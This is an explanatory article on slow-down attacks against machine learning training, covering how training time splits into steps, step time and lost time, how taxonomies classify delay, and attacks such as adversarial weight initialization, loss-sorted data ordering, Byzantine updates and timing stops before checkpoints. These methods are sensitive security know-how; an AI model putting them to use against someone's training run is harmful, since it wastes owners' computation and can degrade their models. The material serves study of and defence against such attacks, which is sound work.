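# Slow-down attacks on machine learning training

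## How a training run works and where its time goes

A slow-down attack on machine learning training deliberately increases the time or computation needed to train a model to a given quality. Accuracy attacks, which are better known, make the finished model perform worse overall, however long the owner trains it. A common method is poisoning, which adds or alters training data in order to do harm. A perfectly executed slow-down attack would leave the owner with the model they wanted, but late and over budget. Security researchers often classify delay under "availability", though they disagree about what the word covers.

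### Learning in steps

Most modern models are large collections of adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and improves them through many small changes. A loss function measures the model's errors on a set of examples as a single number, where lower is better. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Moving every weight a short distance against its gradient usually lowers the loss.

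Working out the gradient over the entire training set before every change would be far too slow, so training software estimates it from a small sample of examples, a batch. The method is stochastic gradient descent, and one update of the weights is a step:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇Lₖ(θₖ)

Here θₖ stands for the weights before the k-th step, Lₖ for the average loss over the k-th batch, ∇Lₖ for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. If η is too low, the model needs many more steps, and if it is too high, the weights overshoot and may never settle.

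One pass through the training set is an epoch. A set of 50,000 images in batches of 100 gives 500 steps per epoch, so 40 epochs take 20,000 steps. Large language models are trained for far fewer epochs. Reflection AI trained its language model Beam for an average of 1.73 epochs on 13.7 trillion distinct tokens (words or fragments of words), according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Why should a gradient from a hundred examples stand in for one from fifty thousand? Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, set out the standard argument. Suppose the training set divides into N batches and the program draws each with the same probability, 1/N. Then the batch gradient is, on average,

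E[∇Lᵢ(θ)] = Σᵢ (1/N) ∇Lᵢ(θ) = ∇L(θ)

which is the gradient over the whole set. Take a model with one weight and four batches whose gradients are 6, 3, 1 and −2. The full gradient is 2, and so is the average draw, yet one draw in four pushes the weight the wrong way. Over many steps such errors tend to cancel, provided that chance really does choose the batches. As Shumailov and colleagues point out, people who run training rarely test or enforce that condition, which gives an opening to anyone who controls the order of the data.

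Early steps usually lower the loss quickly and later ones slowly. Convergence is the stage at which further training no longer improves the model appreciably. This stage has no exact starting point, so researchers who need a number pick a threshold. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) defines convergence time as the step at which accuracy on held-out examples passes 0.97 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or 0.6 for CIFAR-100, a harder collection of photographs. Each threshold is slightly below the best accuracy reached on that task. More generally, time to target is the time, steps or computation that a run needs to reach a fixed loss or accuracy.

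### Many machines, one update

Reflection AI trained Beam for 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic. A single GPU, even if it could hold the model, would have needed more than 280 years. Runs of this size divide the work among many GPUs, usually through synchronous data parallelism. In the version that *SPARe* (2026) describes for very large clusters, each group of GPUs holds a full copy of the model and, at every step, computes a partial gradient from its own share of the data. The groups then combine their partial gradients and all make the same update.

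No group can move on until the combined gradient arrives. If the groups take t₁, t₂ and so on to do their share, and the exchange adds c seconds, the time per step is

t = max(t₁, t₂, …) + c

Engineers overlap part of the exchange with computation, which reduces c, but each step still has to wait for the slowest machine. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of running a cluster of 504 GPUs, reports that one slow machine, called a straggler, stalls the entire job.

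A broken machine is worse than a slow one because it can halt the whole run. *MoFa* (2025) cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, which had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Such a run is possible only because of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the training state from which a stopped run can resume. According to *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026), a checkpoint stores the model's weights, the internal state of the optimiser (the part of the program that computes updates), the step number and anything else needed for a restart.

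After a stop, the job reloads its last checkpoint and repeats the work it had done since. On Lablup's cluster, the job saved a checkpoint every 2.23 hours during the main phase of training. Across 23 abnormal stops, it lost an average of 0.98 hours of work, and reloading took a further 33 minutes on average. Saving more often would discard less work but interrupt training more. If one save takes s and failures arrive every M on average, a standard approximation for the best interval is √(2sM). With Lablup's estimates of 18 seconds and 56.2 hours, the formula gives about 45 minutes, a third of the interval the team used.

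### Three terms

The total time of a run, T, splits into three quantities:

T = K × t + D

K is the number of steps needed to reach the target, t is the average time per step, and D is the time lost to stops and to work that has to be redone. K includes only the steps that contribute to the final model. If a crash forces the machines to redo some steps, the second run of those steps counts toward K, and the time spent on the discarded first run counts toward D.

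People often shorten this formula to K × t, leaving out D. For example, *Losing My Composure* (2026), a study of language models trained on texts from different historical periods, estimates training time from the number of batches per epoch, the number of epochs and the batches processed per second. Leaving out D matters little on the single GPU used there, but it would be a serious error on thousands of GPUs, as the figures for Beam show.

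Beam's first 3,547 steps used 178.53 billion tokens, or about 50.3 million a step, so the full 23.8 trillion tokens took about 473,000 steps. Of the 21.9 days, 77.0% went into steps that the final model kept. That puts t at about 3.08 seconds and D at about five days:

21.9 days ≈ 473,000 × 3.08 seconds + 5.0 days

Other uses of the cluster account for 1.7 of the lost days. The run also recovered from 103 interruptions, taking a median of 9.7 minutes to reach the first resumed step.

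How much a stop adds to D depends heavily on how clear its cause is. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the lost time into detecting the fault, locating it, and then replacing machines, reloading the checkpoint and recomputing lost progress. A failure with a clear error message typically takes about a minute to detect and between two and fifteen minutes to locate. One job that simply hung took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand.

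The terms also overlap. After a restart, Beam's machines needed a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of their normal efficiency. Reflection AI counts those slow steps as productive, so they lengthen t, even though a stop caused the slowdown.

Operators of large clusters already track something close to this decomposition. Wan and colleagues report the ratio of productive time to total time, which reached 97% in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) uses a finer split for Google's clusters: how often a job has all the machines it needs, how often it then makes progress, and how close the program comes to its ideal speed. Both approaches cover D, and Google's also covers t. Neither covers K, so a run that needed twice as many steps as it should could still score perfectly on both.

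### The slow-down factor

The slow-down factor is the time to target under attack divided by the time to target without it:

S = T(attacked) / T(clean)

Suppose a clean run takes 20,000 steps of 0.1 seconds each and loses 500 seconds to stops, for a total of 2,500 seconds. An attack that raises the number of steps to 30,000 brings the total to 3,500 seconds, so S = 1.4. The total time rises by only 40%, although the number of steps rises by 50%, because the time lost to stops, D, does not change. On Beam's figures, 10% more steps would have added about 1.7 days, for a factor of 1.08.

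Increases in the number of steps (K) and the time per step (t) multiply. *Holistic Deep Learning* (2021), which is not about attacks, calculates the combined slow-down for training methods that make a model more robust or more compact. Combining two of these methods made each batch 3.2 times slower and required five times as many steps, so training took about 16 times as long.

The factor means little unless the target is stated with it. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports results from AlgoPerf, a benchmark that ranks training methods by the clock time they need to reach a set score on nine tasks. With targets 10% easier, one baseline method finished a task of predicting clicks on advertisements in about 5% of its usual time, but a language task still took about 75%. An attack that slowed only the last part of learning could therefore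 look enormous or trivial, depending on the target chosen. The benchmark also shows why K and t need to be considered separately. Some methods rank better by steps than by clock time, because each of their steps makes more progress but takes longer. A method that misses the target within the time allowed is given an infinite time, and in that case delay becomes hard to separate from damage to accuracy.

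They are even harder to separate in a run of fixed length. Reflection AI planned Beam's number of steps in advance and lowered the learning rate to a thousandth of its peak by the last step. If someone had slowed the learning in each step, the run would have finished on schedule with a higher loss, and training would have taken longer only if the company chose to continue it.

A worse final loss can be converted into an equivalent slow-down. To compare a training recipe with its standard one, Reflection AI divides the computation the standard recipe would have needed to reach the same loss by the computation actually spent. The slow-down factor S, measured in computation, is the inverse of this ratio. If an attacked run ends at a loss that the clean recipe would have reached with 80% of the computation, then S = 1/0.8 = 1.25. The company treated a difference as real only if it exceeded 5%,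 since random variation between runs can produce smaller ones.

### Who can reach which term

Shumailov and colleagues list places where someone could interfere with the order of the training data alone: the operating system, the disk, the storage manager, the sampling software and the code that fetches batches in advance. They note that different parties may control these components when the model is large.

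A data supplier can influence the fewest parts of a training run. Beam's web text came from third-party providers and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Suppliers of such text influence what the batches contain, and so possibly K, but they normally have no influence over how fast the machines run or how often they stop.

The author of a software library can change all three terms. In one experiment in *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* (2019), the attacker cuts the learning rate from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶. Training time rises, but accuracy also falls, so the attack does more than delay training. The best examples for t and D come from Beam and involve no attacker. Replacing one normalisation routine with a faster one shortened each step by 10%. An early method of collecting diagnostic measurements took about 15 seconds, so using it at every step would have made the run's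 three-second steps about six times as long. A bug in a communication library kept some network failures from raising an error, so jobs sat idle until a timer killed them.

An insider, someone with legitimate access to the code or the machines, has at least as much reach. In 2024 the Chinese technology company ByteDance dismissed an intern for interfering with colleagues' training jobs. 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, collects conflicting accounts of what he did. He says that he froze or stopped another intern's program about five times in ten days, which would add to D. Former colleagues allege months of tampering that also affected the optimiser and data shuffling, which would change K and perhaps model quality. A court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, and 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports that ByteDance has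 appealed.

Another user of the same cluster doesn't need access to the training code to slow a run, because their jobs may share storage, network and machines. On Lablup's cluster, a request to write checkpoint data took 2.03 seconds on average, 93% of which was spent queued behind other requests. That queue formed because the job's own machines were all writing at once, but another user who put load on the same storage would lengthen it. Such a user can affect t and D but has hardly any influence on K.

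A participant in shared training contributes a machine and its updates to a run that others also depend on. In a synchronous run, a slow participant raises t for everyone, and one who drops out can add to D. Some systems avoid the waiting by accepting updates late, which raises K instead. *Toward Understanding the Impact of Staleness in Distributed Machine Learning* (2018) measured this effect with honest but delayed updates. Training took up to six times as many batches to reach the same accuracy, though in most cases it did reach it.

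## Three views of what a slowed training run is

Suppose two companies train the same model and end with identical weights, but one finishes a month late because somebody tampered with its run. Testing the finished models could not reveal which run was tampered with. Some researchers would count the delay as a harm in its own right. Others would call it a weak form of lost accuracy, since the company had a worse model during that month than it should have had. Many engineers would treat it like any other problem in a data centre.

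Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "availability". Security specialists traditionally sort harms to a computer system under confidentiality (who can read its information), integrity (whether it behaves correctly) and availability (whether people can use it when they need it). A denial-of-service attack that floods a website with requests until it stops responding breaches the site's availability. These categories suit a running service, but during training the service does not exist yet. An attacker can delay the future service or spoil it, and authors disagree about which of these counts as a loss of availability.

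### Delay as a harm of its own

Shumailov and colleagues treat a slowed training run as a delay. They define the availability of training as the time and effort it takes to train a model, and they classify lost accuracy under integrity. They concede that availability could also mean a model's ability to reach its original accuracy, but set that meaning aside because their integrity attacks already cover it. The distinction is therefore partly a choice about classification, and their own results do not fit clearly into either category. After a single epoch of tampering, one model's performance was still 3% lower at epoch 100, which might be a very long delay or a permanent loss.

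A better reason for a separate category is that defenders have to monitor different things. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, that owners can usually detect availability poisoning by monitoring accuracy and similar measures, because the poisoning makes them much worse. Monitoring those measures wouldn't reveal an attack that only delays training. The finished model would pass every test, and the owner might never learn that it had cost twice what it should. To catch such an attack, the owner has to monitor training time and computing costs, and know what both should be.

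In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld point out that poisoning can harm computation as well as accuracy, and compare the result to denial of service. Their own attack increases the computation needed to delete a person's data from a trained model, while barely changing the model's accuracy. Because it slows deletion rather than initial training, it is only an analogy for a slowed training run. But it shows that someone who corrupts training data isn't necessarily trying to make the model worse.

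At least one practical tool also makes this separation. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) sets out a method for scoring the risks that attacks pose to a particular machine learning system. It lists eleven possible impacts, including greater use of resources during training and incorrect outputs for all inputs. Its example of the first is a model that takes twice as long to converge, a slow-down factor of 2. Both impacts come under availability, but the system's owner rates the severity of each one separately, from very low to very high. A company that retrains its model every night can therefore rate delay as severe, regardless of how it rates errors.

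The distinction does not survive the rest of the calculation, however. Shapira and colleagues also match each type of attack to the impacts it can have. Every availability attack that works by poisoning training data gets the same set: longer training, wrong outputs, and costlier answers from the finished model. The ratings then combine into one impact score, which rises with the number of impacts and with their severity. If the ratings are s₁, s₂ and so on, each between 0 and 1, a rule that behaves in this way is

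I = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

An owner who rates longer training at 0.8, wrong outputs at 0.2 and answers that use more resources at 0 gets a score of 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.84. An owner with the first two ratings reversed gets the same score for the same list of attacks, despite being more worried about wrong outputs than about delay. The method rates the harms separately but does not distinguish the attacks that cause them. The team may have had few attacks to distinguish, since availability attacks of every kind make up about 4% of the attack records it collected from published research.

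When the team tried the method on an email security system, the system's owners said availability attacks worried them less than others because the disruption tends to alert them. This is reasonable for an attack that wrecks a model, but much less reassuring for one that adds 10% to the training time.

### Delay as lost accuracy

Much of the literature on poisoning uses "availability" for what Shumailov and colleagues exclude. *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Zhao and Lao, 2020) defines availability attacks as those that lower a model's overall accuracy, and equates them with denial of service. It defines integrity attacks as those that cause errors on specific inputs.

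A model that is wrong often enough is unavailable for practical purposes, which is the rationale for using the security term this way. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack on spam filters in which the attackers put long runs of words from legitimate email into spam, then added that spam to the training data. Filters trained on it began to reject legitimate messages. Such a filter runs as fast as ever, but people who need their email can't leave it on.

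They have no heading for an attack that delays a model without making it worse, though their general definition of an availability attack seems to leave room for one. Such an attack disrupts other people's ability "to obtain timely and reliable access" to a system's services, and a model that arrives a month late is not timely. But they add that the effects typically appear once the model is in use, even when the attack begins in training. The three routes they name are poisoned data, poisoned model parameters, and queries that make a running model waste time and energy. In their detailed discussion of poisoning, they define an availability attack as one that degrades the model on all inputs.

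| Source | What availability means | Where lower overall accuracy belongs | Where longer training belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Time and effort needed to train | Integrity | Availability |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Timely and reliable access to a system's services | Availability | No heading of its own |
| Zhao and Lao | Overall accuracy | Availability | Not considered |
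| Shapira and colleagues | Correct outputs and normal use of resources | Availability | Availability, as a separate impact |

The argument that delay and lost accuracy are the same thing starts from a graph of loss against computation. The curve for a clean run falls, and the curve for a slowed run lies above and to the right of it. The horizontal gap between the curves is how much more computation the slowed run needs to reach a given loss, which is the delay. The vertical gap is how much worse the slowed model is after a given amount of computation, which is the lost accuracy. Both gaps separate the same two curves, so an attack that creates one also creates the other.

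The standard mathematics of poisoning conceals this. In simplified form, Zhao and Lao write the attacker's problem as

choose P to maximise L_val(θ*), where θ* minimises L_train(θ; X ∪ P)

Here X is the clean training data, P the poisoned examples, L_train the loss on the training data, L_val the loss on held-out data, and θ* the weights that training would reach if it ran to the minimum. The formula does not include the number of steps, so poisoned examples that left θ* unchanged but made training take ten times as long to reach it would not count as an attack. One fix is to replace θ* with the weights after the K steps that the owner can run, so that any delay raises the loss. For their own problem, Marchant and colleagues keep the nested form but have the attacker maximise the amount of computation instead of the loss. Both formulas are coherent, and the choice between them depends on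 what one thinks the victim has lost.

Research on Byzantine workers, participants in distributed training who may send arbitrary updates, also conflates the two harms. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, compared defences for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model by sending updates to a central server. They say most work on Byzantine attacks is about "convergence prevention", and in the next sentence they say the attackers aim to degrade the shared model.

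One of the attacks they study shows how natural it is to treat these as a single harm. Suppose that m of n participants are hostile and know the average honest update, g. Each hostile participant sends −εg, an update in the opposite direction whose size depends on ε. The server averages everything it receives and gets

g × [n − m(1 + ε)] / n

The attacker's choice of ε determines whether training slows, stops or makes the model worse. With 20 participants, 4 of them hostile, and ε = 0.5, the average update is 0.7g. The model moves in the right direction but only 70% as far, so training can still converge. If progress is proportional to the length of the update, training takes about 1.4 times as many steps. At ε = 4 the average is zero and the model does not change. At ε = 100, a value that Li and colleagues tested, the average is −19.2g and the model rapidly gets worse.

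But someone who counts delay as a separate harm can reply that the scale from 0.5 to 100 has a boundary at ε = 4. Below that value the model can still reach its target, but above it the model cannot, however long the owner waits. The boundary also depends on how the server combines the updates. Li and colleagues report that several defensive methods do worse than plain averaging against the milder attack, which can get past them and reverse the direction of the update.

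### Exchanging delay for accuracy

If delay and lost accuracy are two measurements of one gap, there should be an exchange rate between them. A simple model of training supplies one. Let the loss after an amount of computation C be

L(C) = F + aC^(−0.05)

Suppose the loss after computation C is F + aC^(−0.05), where the exponent is illustrative. F is the loss that no amount of computation removes, and aC^(−0.05) is the reducible loss. An attack with slow-down factor S gives the run the same loss as a clean run with computation C/S. If the deadline is fixed, the attack therefore multiplies the reducible loss by S^0.05. If the target loss is fixed, the owner needs S times the computation to reach it.

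| Slow-down factor | Extra computation under a fixed target | Rise in reducible loss under a fixed deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 100% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 900% | 12% |

The same attack can make one owner use 10% more computation and leave another with a reducible loss 0.5% higher, depending on each owner's rule for stopping. For small slow-downs, the percentage increase in reducible loss is roughly the percentage increase in computation multiplied by the exponent. An exponent of 0.5 would have made the loss in the first row 4.9% higher.

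Wasted computation and higher loss can be converted into each other, as the argument from the graph requires, but the conversion can mislead because a large waste of computation corresponds to a very small rise in loss. If the floor is 1.70 and the reducible loss is 0.30, the total is 2.00, and a slow-down factor of 1.10 raises it to 2.0014. Few people would call that rise an attack, but 10% of the computation in a large run is a great deal of machine time, and it is twice the 5% margin that Reflection AI allowed for random variation.

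Conversely, an attacker would need a slow-down factor of 6.7 to raise the reducible loss by 10% through delay alone, so slowing training is a poor way to make a model worse. An attacker who wants to delay the model might do well to damage its accuracy slightly, provided that the owner insists on reaching the target.

The conversion assumes that the attack stretches the whole curve by a constant factor, which real attacks may not do. Suppose an attacker wipes out the progress from one early stretch of training and then leaves. The run loses a fixed amount of computation, which might be 10% of a short run but only 1% of a run ten times as long. The slow-down factor therefore approaches 1 as the target gets harder and takes longer to reach.

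An attack might instead raise the floor, F. If F goes from 1.70 to 1.71 and nothing else changes, the run needs about twice the computation to reach a loss of 2.00. An observer who measured only at that target would report a slow-down factor of 2 and might conclude that the run was only delayed. But the factor is about 2.8 at a target of 1.90, and no amount of computation will bring the loss down to 1.71. A single measurement therefore cannot distinguish delay from permanent damage. Measurements at several targets might, because as the target loss decreases, the factor stays constant if the attack stretches the curve, falls if it caused a single setback, and grows without limit if it raised the floor.

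Two models with equal loss can also differ in what they do well, and the formula doesn't measure that difference. It is also based on the assumption that the owner can simply add extra computation at the end. In a run like Beam's, where the learning rate follows a schedule set in advance, training for another 10% would mean changing that schedule.

Some slow-downs don't reduce accuracy even when the number of training steps is fixed. If an attacker raises K, the number of steps needed, the run ends on time with a worse model. If the attacker instead raises t or D, by slowing or stopping the machines, the run ends late but produces exactly the same model it would have without the attack. Treating delay as lost accuracy is therefore correct for such a run only when the attacker raises K.

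### Delay as a fault

People who run large clusters take a more practical view because interruptions are routine for them. They find the machine responsible, replace it, reload a checkpoint and resume training. These steps work equally well whether a network card is wearing out or a colleague is sabotaging the job, so operators have little reason to determine the cause before restarting.

The theory of distributed systems gives this attitude some support. Li and colleagues use "Byzantine failures" for both faulty communication and malice, and a defence that can withstand arbitrary updates works regardless of why they were sent. NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, also leaves out slow machines, whether the slowdown is accidental or deliberate. It excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, and it assigns attacks on the platforms beneath AI systems to traditional cybersecurity.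 Under this division, an accidental slowdown is a maintenance problem and a deliberate one is an ordinary security problem, so neither calls for a special theory of attacks on learning.

A saboteur can time stops to destroy more work than accidental stops usually do. The 23 abnormal stops on Lablup's cluster destroyed about 23 hours of work in total. If a saboteur who knew the checkpoint schedule had stopped the job just before a save each time, the same number of stops would have destroyed about 51 hours. Engineers set the interval between checkpoints based on the failures they have seen, and an attack may not follow the same pattern.

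Marchant and colleagues make a similar criticism of methods for deleting data from trained models. These methods looked efficient in experiments because the researchers assumed that users would not try to slow them down. Good average performance gives little protection against someone who searches for the worst case. Also, replacing a faulty network card ends the slowdown it caused, but a saboteur can move to another machine.

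Treating delay as a fault can also miss an attack. The repair routine deals with machines, and so only with t and D. If somebody has supplied data from which the model learns slowly, every machine is healthy and every step takes its normal time, so there is nothing to replace.

Intent also matters once the job is running again. ByteDance dismissed the intern who interfered with its training and took him to court, rather than treating the interference like a defective component. An engineer can restart a job without knowing why it stopped, but may need to know the cause to prevent it from stopping again.

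### Attacks on the finished model

Slowing a model's training is easy to confuse with slowing its answers, because the names overlap. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, survey attacks that increase the work, energy or time a running model needs to respond. They note that other authors call these "slowdown attacks", among several other names. Marchant and colleagues call their attack on deletion a "slow-down attack".

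The best-known attacks on running models use sponge examples, which are inputs designed to use as much time or energy as possible. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers who introduced them increased the response time of Microsoft Azure's translator 6,000-fold. Many of the intermediate values in a neural network are zero for a typical input, and some chips save energy by skipping them. In one version of the attack, the attacker looks for an input that produces fewer zeros. Another attack, DeepSloth, targets networks with several exits, which let easy inputs leave after a few layers. The attacker alters an input so that it misses the early exits and uses more of the network.

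Sponge poisoning, by Cinà and colleagues, is closer to a training slow-down because the attacker acts during training. The attacker still aims to make the finished model expensive to run, again by reducing the number of zeros among its intermediate values. Training may take no longer than usual, and the owner bears the extra expense afterwards, with every query. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list six attacks that take place during training and mark only one, by Chen and colleagues (2023), as an attempt to increase the time and cost of training itself.

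Gu and colleagues offer a useful way to separate these cases. They distinguish what makes a computation use more resources from how the attacker causes this, and they treat poisoned data as one of several ways to deliver an attack. Knowing when an attacker interferes is therefore not enough to tell what they are attacking.

The mechanisms also differ, because most attacks on running models rely on the amount of computation varying with the input. An ordinary training step does roughly the same arithmetic whichever examples are in the batch, so a sponge example can add little computation. Shumailov and colleagues, some of whom also worked on sponge examples, write that these exploit optimisations in hardware and in particular models, while reordering the data exploits training's reliance on random batches.

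Attacks on answering and attacks on training overlap in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers during training and learns from their scores. Longer answers make the training steps longer, so an attack that lengthens answers also slows training.

One finding about running models does apply to training. Gu and colleagues argue that the size of a slow-down does not by itself determine whether a system fails. Failure also depends on how much slack the system has, whether a time limit cuts the computation short, whether delays accumulate, and what happens when a result comes late. If a training run slows by 10%, a company with a month to spare loses some computing time, while a company due to launch on the day the run was scheduled to end has to choose between a late model and an unfinished one.

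### Questions that divide the views

The case for treating delay as a separate harm needs at least one convincing example of an attack that slows an ordinary training run without lowering the quality it would eventually reach. If every attempt also lowers final quality, delay is an early symptom of lost accuracy, and writers on poisoning lose little by not treating it separately. Attacks on the starting weights, the order of the data and the data themselves are all relevant to this question.

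The conversion expresses a delay in terms of computation and loss, but neither is what a company ultimately cares about. If the delay only adds some machine time, operators already budget for worse. A rival who gains a month from it might value it very differently.

An owner may be unable to tell, while a run is still going, whether someone has slowed it deliberately. If sabotage and ordinary faults leave the same traces, engineers have good reason to ignore intent, at least until the job is running again. If the traces differ, ignoring intent discards information that could prevent the next attack.

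Designers built existing defences to protect accuracy or to survive broken machines, so these defences may not prevent delay. A method that rejects harmful updates may still accept unhelpful ones, and a filter that discards honest data to be safe may itself slow the run.

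## Can starting weights or data order delay training without lowering the final result?

Slowing the machines delays a run without changing the model, but raising K, the number of steps, requires interfering with learning itself, which may also harm the finished model. Researchers have tried to raise K by manipulating the starting weights and the order of the training examples, both of which owners usually set at random.

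### Silencing neurons before training starts

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies an activation function. In most of the experiments on starting weights, that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A neuron whose total is negative for every example always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights don't change that output, so the gradient for those weights is zero and training never updates them.

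In *Adversarial Initialization*, Grosse, Trost and colleagues turn this weakness into an attack. The attacker tampers with the software library that generates the starting weights so that it rearranges the numbers it draws without changing their values.

Take two positive inputs that feed two neurons, which in turn feed two more. Suppose the weights in the first layer are 0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.4. The attacker gives both negative weights to the first neuron, which falls silent, and both positive weights to the second. The weights in the next layer are 0.6, 0.1, −0.3 and −0.5. Here the attacker puts the positive weights on the connections from the silent neuron, where they multiply zero, and the negative weights on the connections from the active one. If both inputs are 1, and there are no other terms, the outputs are

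first layer: ReLU(−0.2 − 0.4) = 0 and ReLU(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.8

second layer: ReLU(0.6 × 0 − 0.3 × 0.8) = 0 and ReLU(0.1 × 0 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 0

Any other positive inputs would also give zero, so the network cannot learn.

Rearranging the weights leaves their mean and variance unchanged, so an owner who checks only these will find nothing wrong. But this arrangement would almost never arise by chance. In a layer with W weights, the probability that the smaller half all end up in one block is ((W/2)!)²/W!. That is 1 in 12,870 for 16 weights, and far smaller for the roughly 307,000 weights in the first layer of the networks that the team trained on small greyscale images.

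In a real layer, the sorted weights make a negative total likely but not certain. According to the team's statistical analysis, the likelihood grows with the number of inputs and hardly depends on the data. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know what the victim is training the model to do, but the attack mostly fails on very small networks.

Silencing the whole network would reveal the attack, so the team tested two milder versions. The "soft knockout" puts a fraction r of the weights, less than half, into the low block, so some neurons may still be active. The "shift attack" silences all but a chosen number of neurons.

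### Late, failed or apparently early

For each setting, Grosse and colleagues trained 50 networks from 50 random seeds and compared them with untampered networks from the same seeds. One dataset was Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and each network trained on it for 300 epochs. With the soft knockout at r = 0.2, most networks reached normal accuracy but took more epochs on average. Above r = 0.3, every network's accuracy stayed at 10%, the same as guessing. They conclude that a network can recover from a bad start as long as it has some chance of updating its weights.

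The result at r = 0.2 is the best evidence from this work that an attacker can raise K without changing final accuracy. But a slightly larger r makes training fail completely instead of delaying it, and the attacker has to choose r before training begins.

The measurement also has a weakness. *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, a later version of the same work, measures training time by the epoch of best accuracy, not by the time taken to reach a target accuracy. A network could pass 89% at the usual epoch and reach 90% a hundred epochs later, which would count as a long delay even though the owner had a good model on time. A network that never learns often scores best in its first epoch, so it would count as the fastest to train.

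This oddity explains the results for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. An untampered network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, reached about 65% accuracy. Under the soft knockout, the best accuracy was below 50% and usually came near the start of training, after which the networks got worse. Under the shift attack, most networks failed at the stronger setting, and average accuracy at the milder setting was between 43% and 50%. Measured training time mostly fell, but only because the networks stopped improving early, so these attacks lower accuracy rather than delay training.

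On Fashion-MNIST, the shift attack both lowered accuracy and delayed training. With only four or eight active neurons, accuracy fell from over 90% to just over 50% in the worst case, and the best epoch came about 50 epochs later. Twelve active neurons were enough for normal accuracy. An owner could respond to the lost accuracy by building a larger network, but Grosse and colleagues point out that the attacker would still gain, because a larger network takes longer to train.

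The largest delays occurred on the smallest tasks. *Adversarial Initialization* reports training times between 2 and 10 times longer on small datasets, including one of 690 credit applications and one of 4,601 emails. One attack used a program to search for starting weights that made the network's outputs as small as possible. Each network then either failed completely or reached its original accuracy more slowly. On the emails, giving the starting weights the wrong variance also lengthened training without changing accuracy, though an owner could notice the changed variance. Both results look like real delays, but networks this small need so little computation that even a tenfold delay adds little.

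Whether such an attack only delays training or also lowers final accuracy depends in part on how long the owner is willing to train. For the later version, the team read the answers to 115 questions on two programming forums, all about networks that did badly on both training and test data. The most common advice was to look for a bug (32.2% of questions), do something about the data (31.3%) or change the model (30.4%). Answers to only five questions (4.3%) suggested training for longer. Answers to four gave advice that could have exposed the attack, but three of those four questions were about networks that were plainly not learning or whose loss was diverging. The percentages are rough, because the team's counts of collected, excluded and classified posts do not add up. Still, an owner who followed the usual advice might redesign a network that only needed more training.

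### Why the order of the data matters

The order of examples matters even when every epoch uses the same ones, because each step changes the weights, and the next batch's gradient depends on those weights.

For example, a model might have one weight θ, which starts at 0, and a learning rate of 0.1. Batch A's gradient is 6 + θ and batch B's is −2 + 5θ. If A comes first, the weight moves to −0.6, where B's gradient is −5, and then to −0.1. If B comes first, the weight moves to 0.2, where A's gradient is 6.2, and then to −0.42. Putting B first therefore moves the weight about four times as far from its starting point.

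Shumailov and colleagues write the general case, for an epoch of N batches, as

θ(end) = θ(start) − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ﹤ⱼ₎ Hⱼgₖ + smaller terms

Here gⱼ is the gradient of batch j at the starting weights, and Hⱼ describes how quickly that gradient changes as the weights move. Only the second sum depends on the order, because it pairs each batch with the batches before it. In the example, this sum is 0.01 × 5 × 6 = 0.30 when A comes first and 0.01 × 1 × (−2) = −0.02 when B comes first, which accounts for the whole difference between the two orders.

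The team also proves when sorting the batches by gradient is sure to enlarge this term on average. The proof covers a single weight, small steps and gradients that follow a normal distribution. The condition is

σ/μ ≥ √π × (M/m − 1)

where μ is the average batch gradient, σ is the spread around it, and M and m are upper and lower limits on the curvature H. If the curvature varies by no more than a factor of two, the spread has to be at least 1.8 times the average. Large batches therefore protect the owner, because averaging over more examples reduces σ and leaves μ alone.

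The formula is more useful for explaining how the attack works than for predicting how much damage it does. It is accurate when the learning rate multiplied by the number of batches is small. In the main experiments on CIFAR-10, an epoch had about 1,560 batches and the learning rate was 0.1, so the "smaller terms" may not have been small. That rate is also 100 times the one Grosse and colleagues used with the same optimiser, Adam. Shumailov and colleagues found that their attacks work well only if the learning rate is high enough.

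Calculating the order-dependent term directly would take a lot of computation, so their attacker ranks examples by their loss instead, since examples that a model gets badly wrong usually have large gradients. An attacker with no access to the victim's model trains a smaller substitute, called a surrogate, on the same data. During the first epoch, the attacker only records the data and trains the surrogate. After that, the attacker ranks all the data by the surrogate's loss and supplies it in a harmful order, such as lowest to highest. In the published version of the paper, Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that the link between loss and gradient may not hold for every model.

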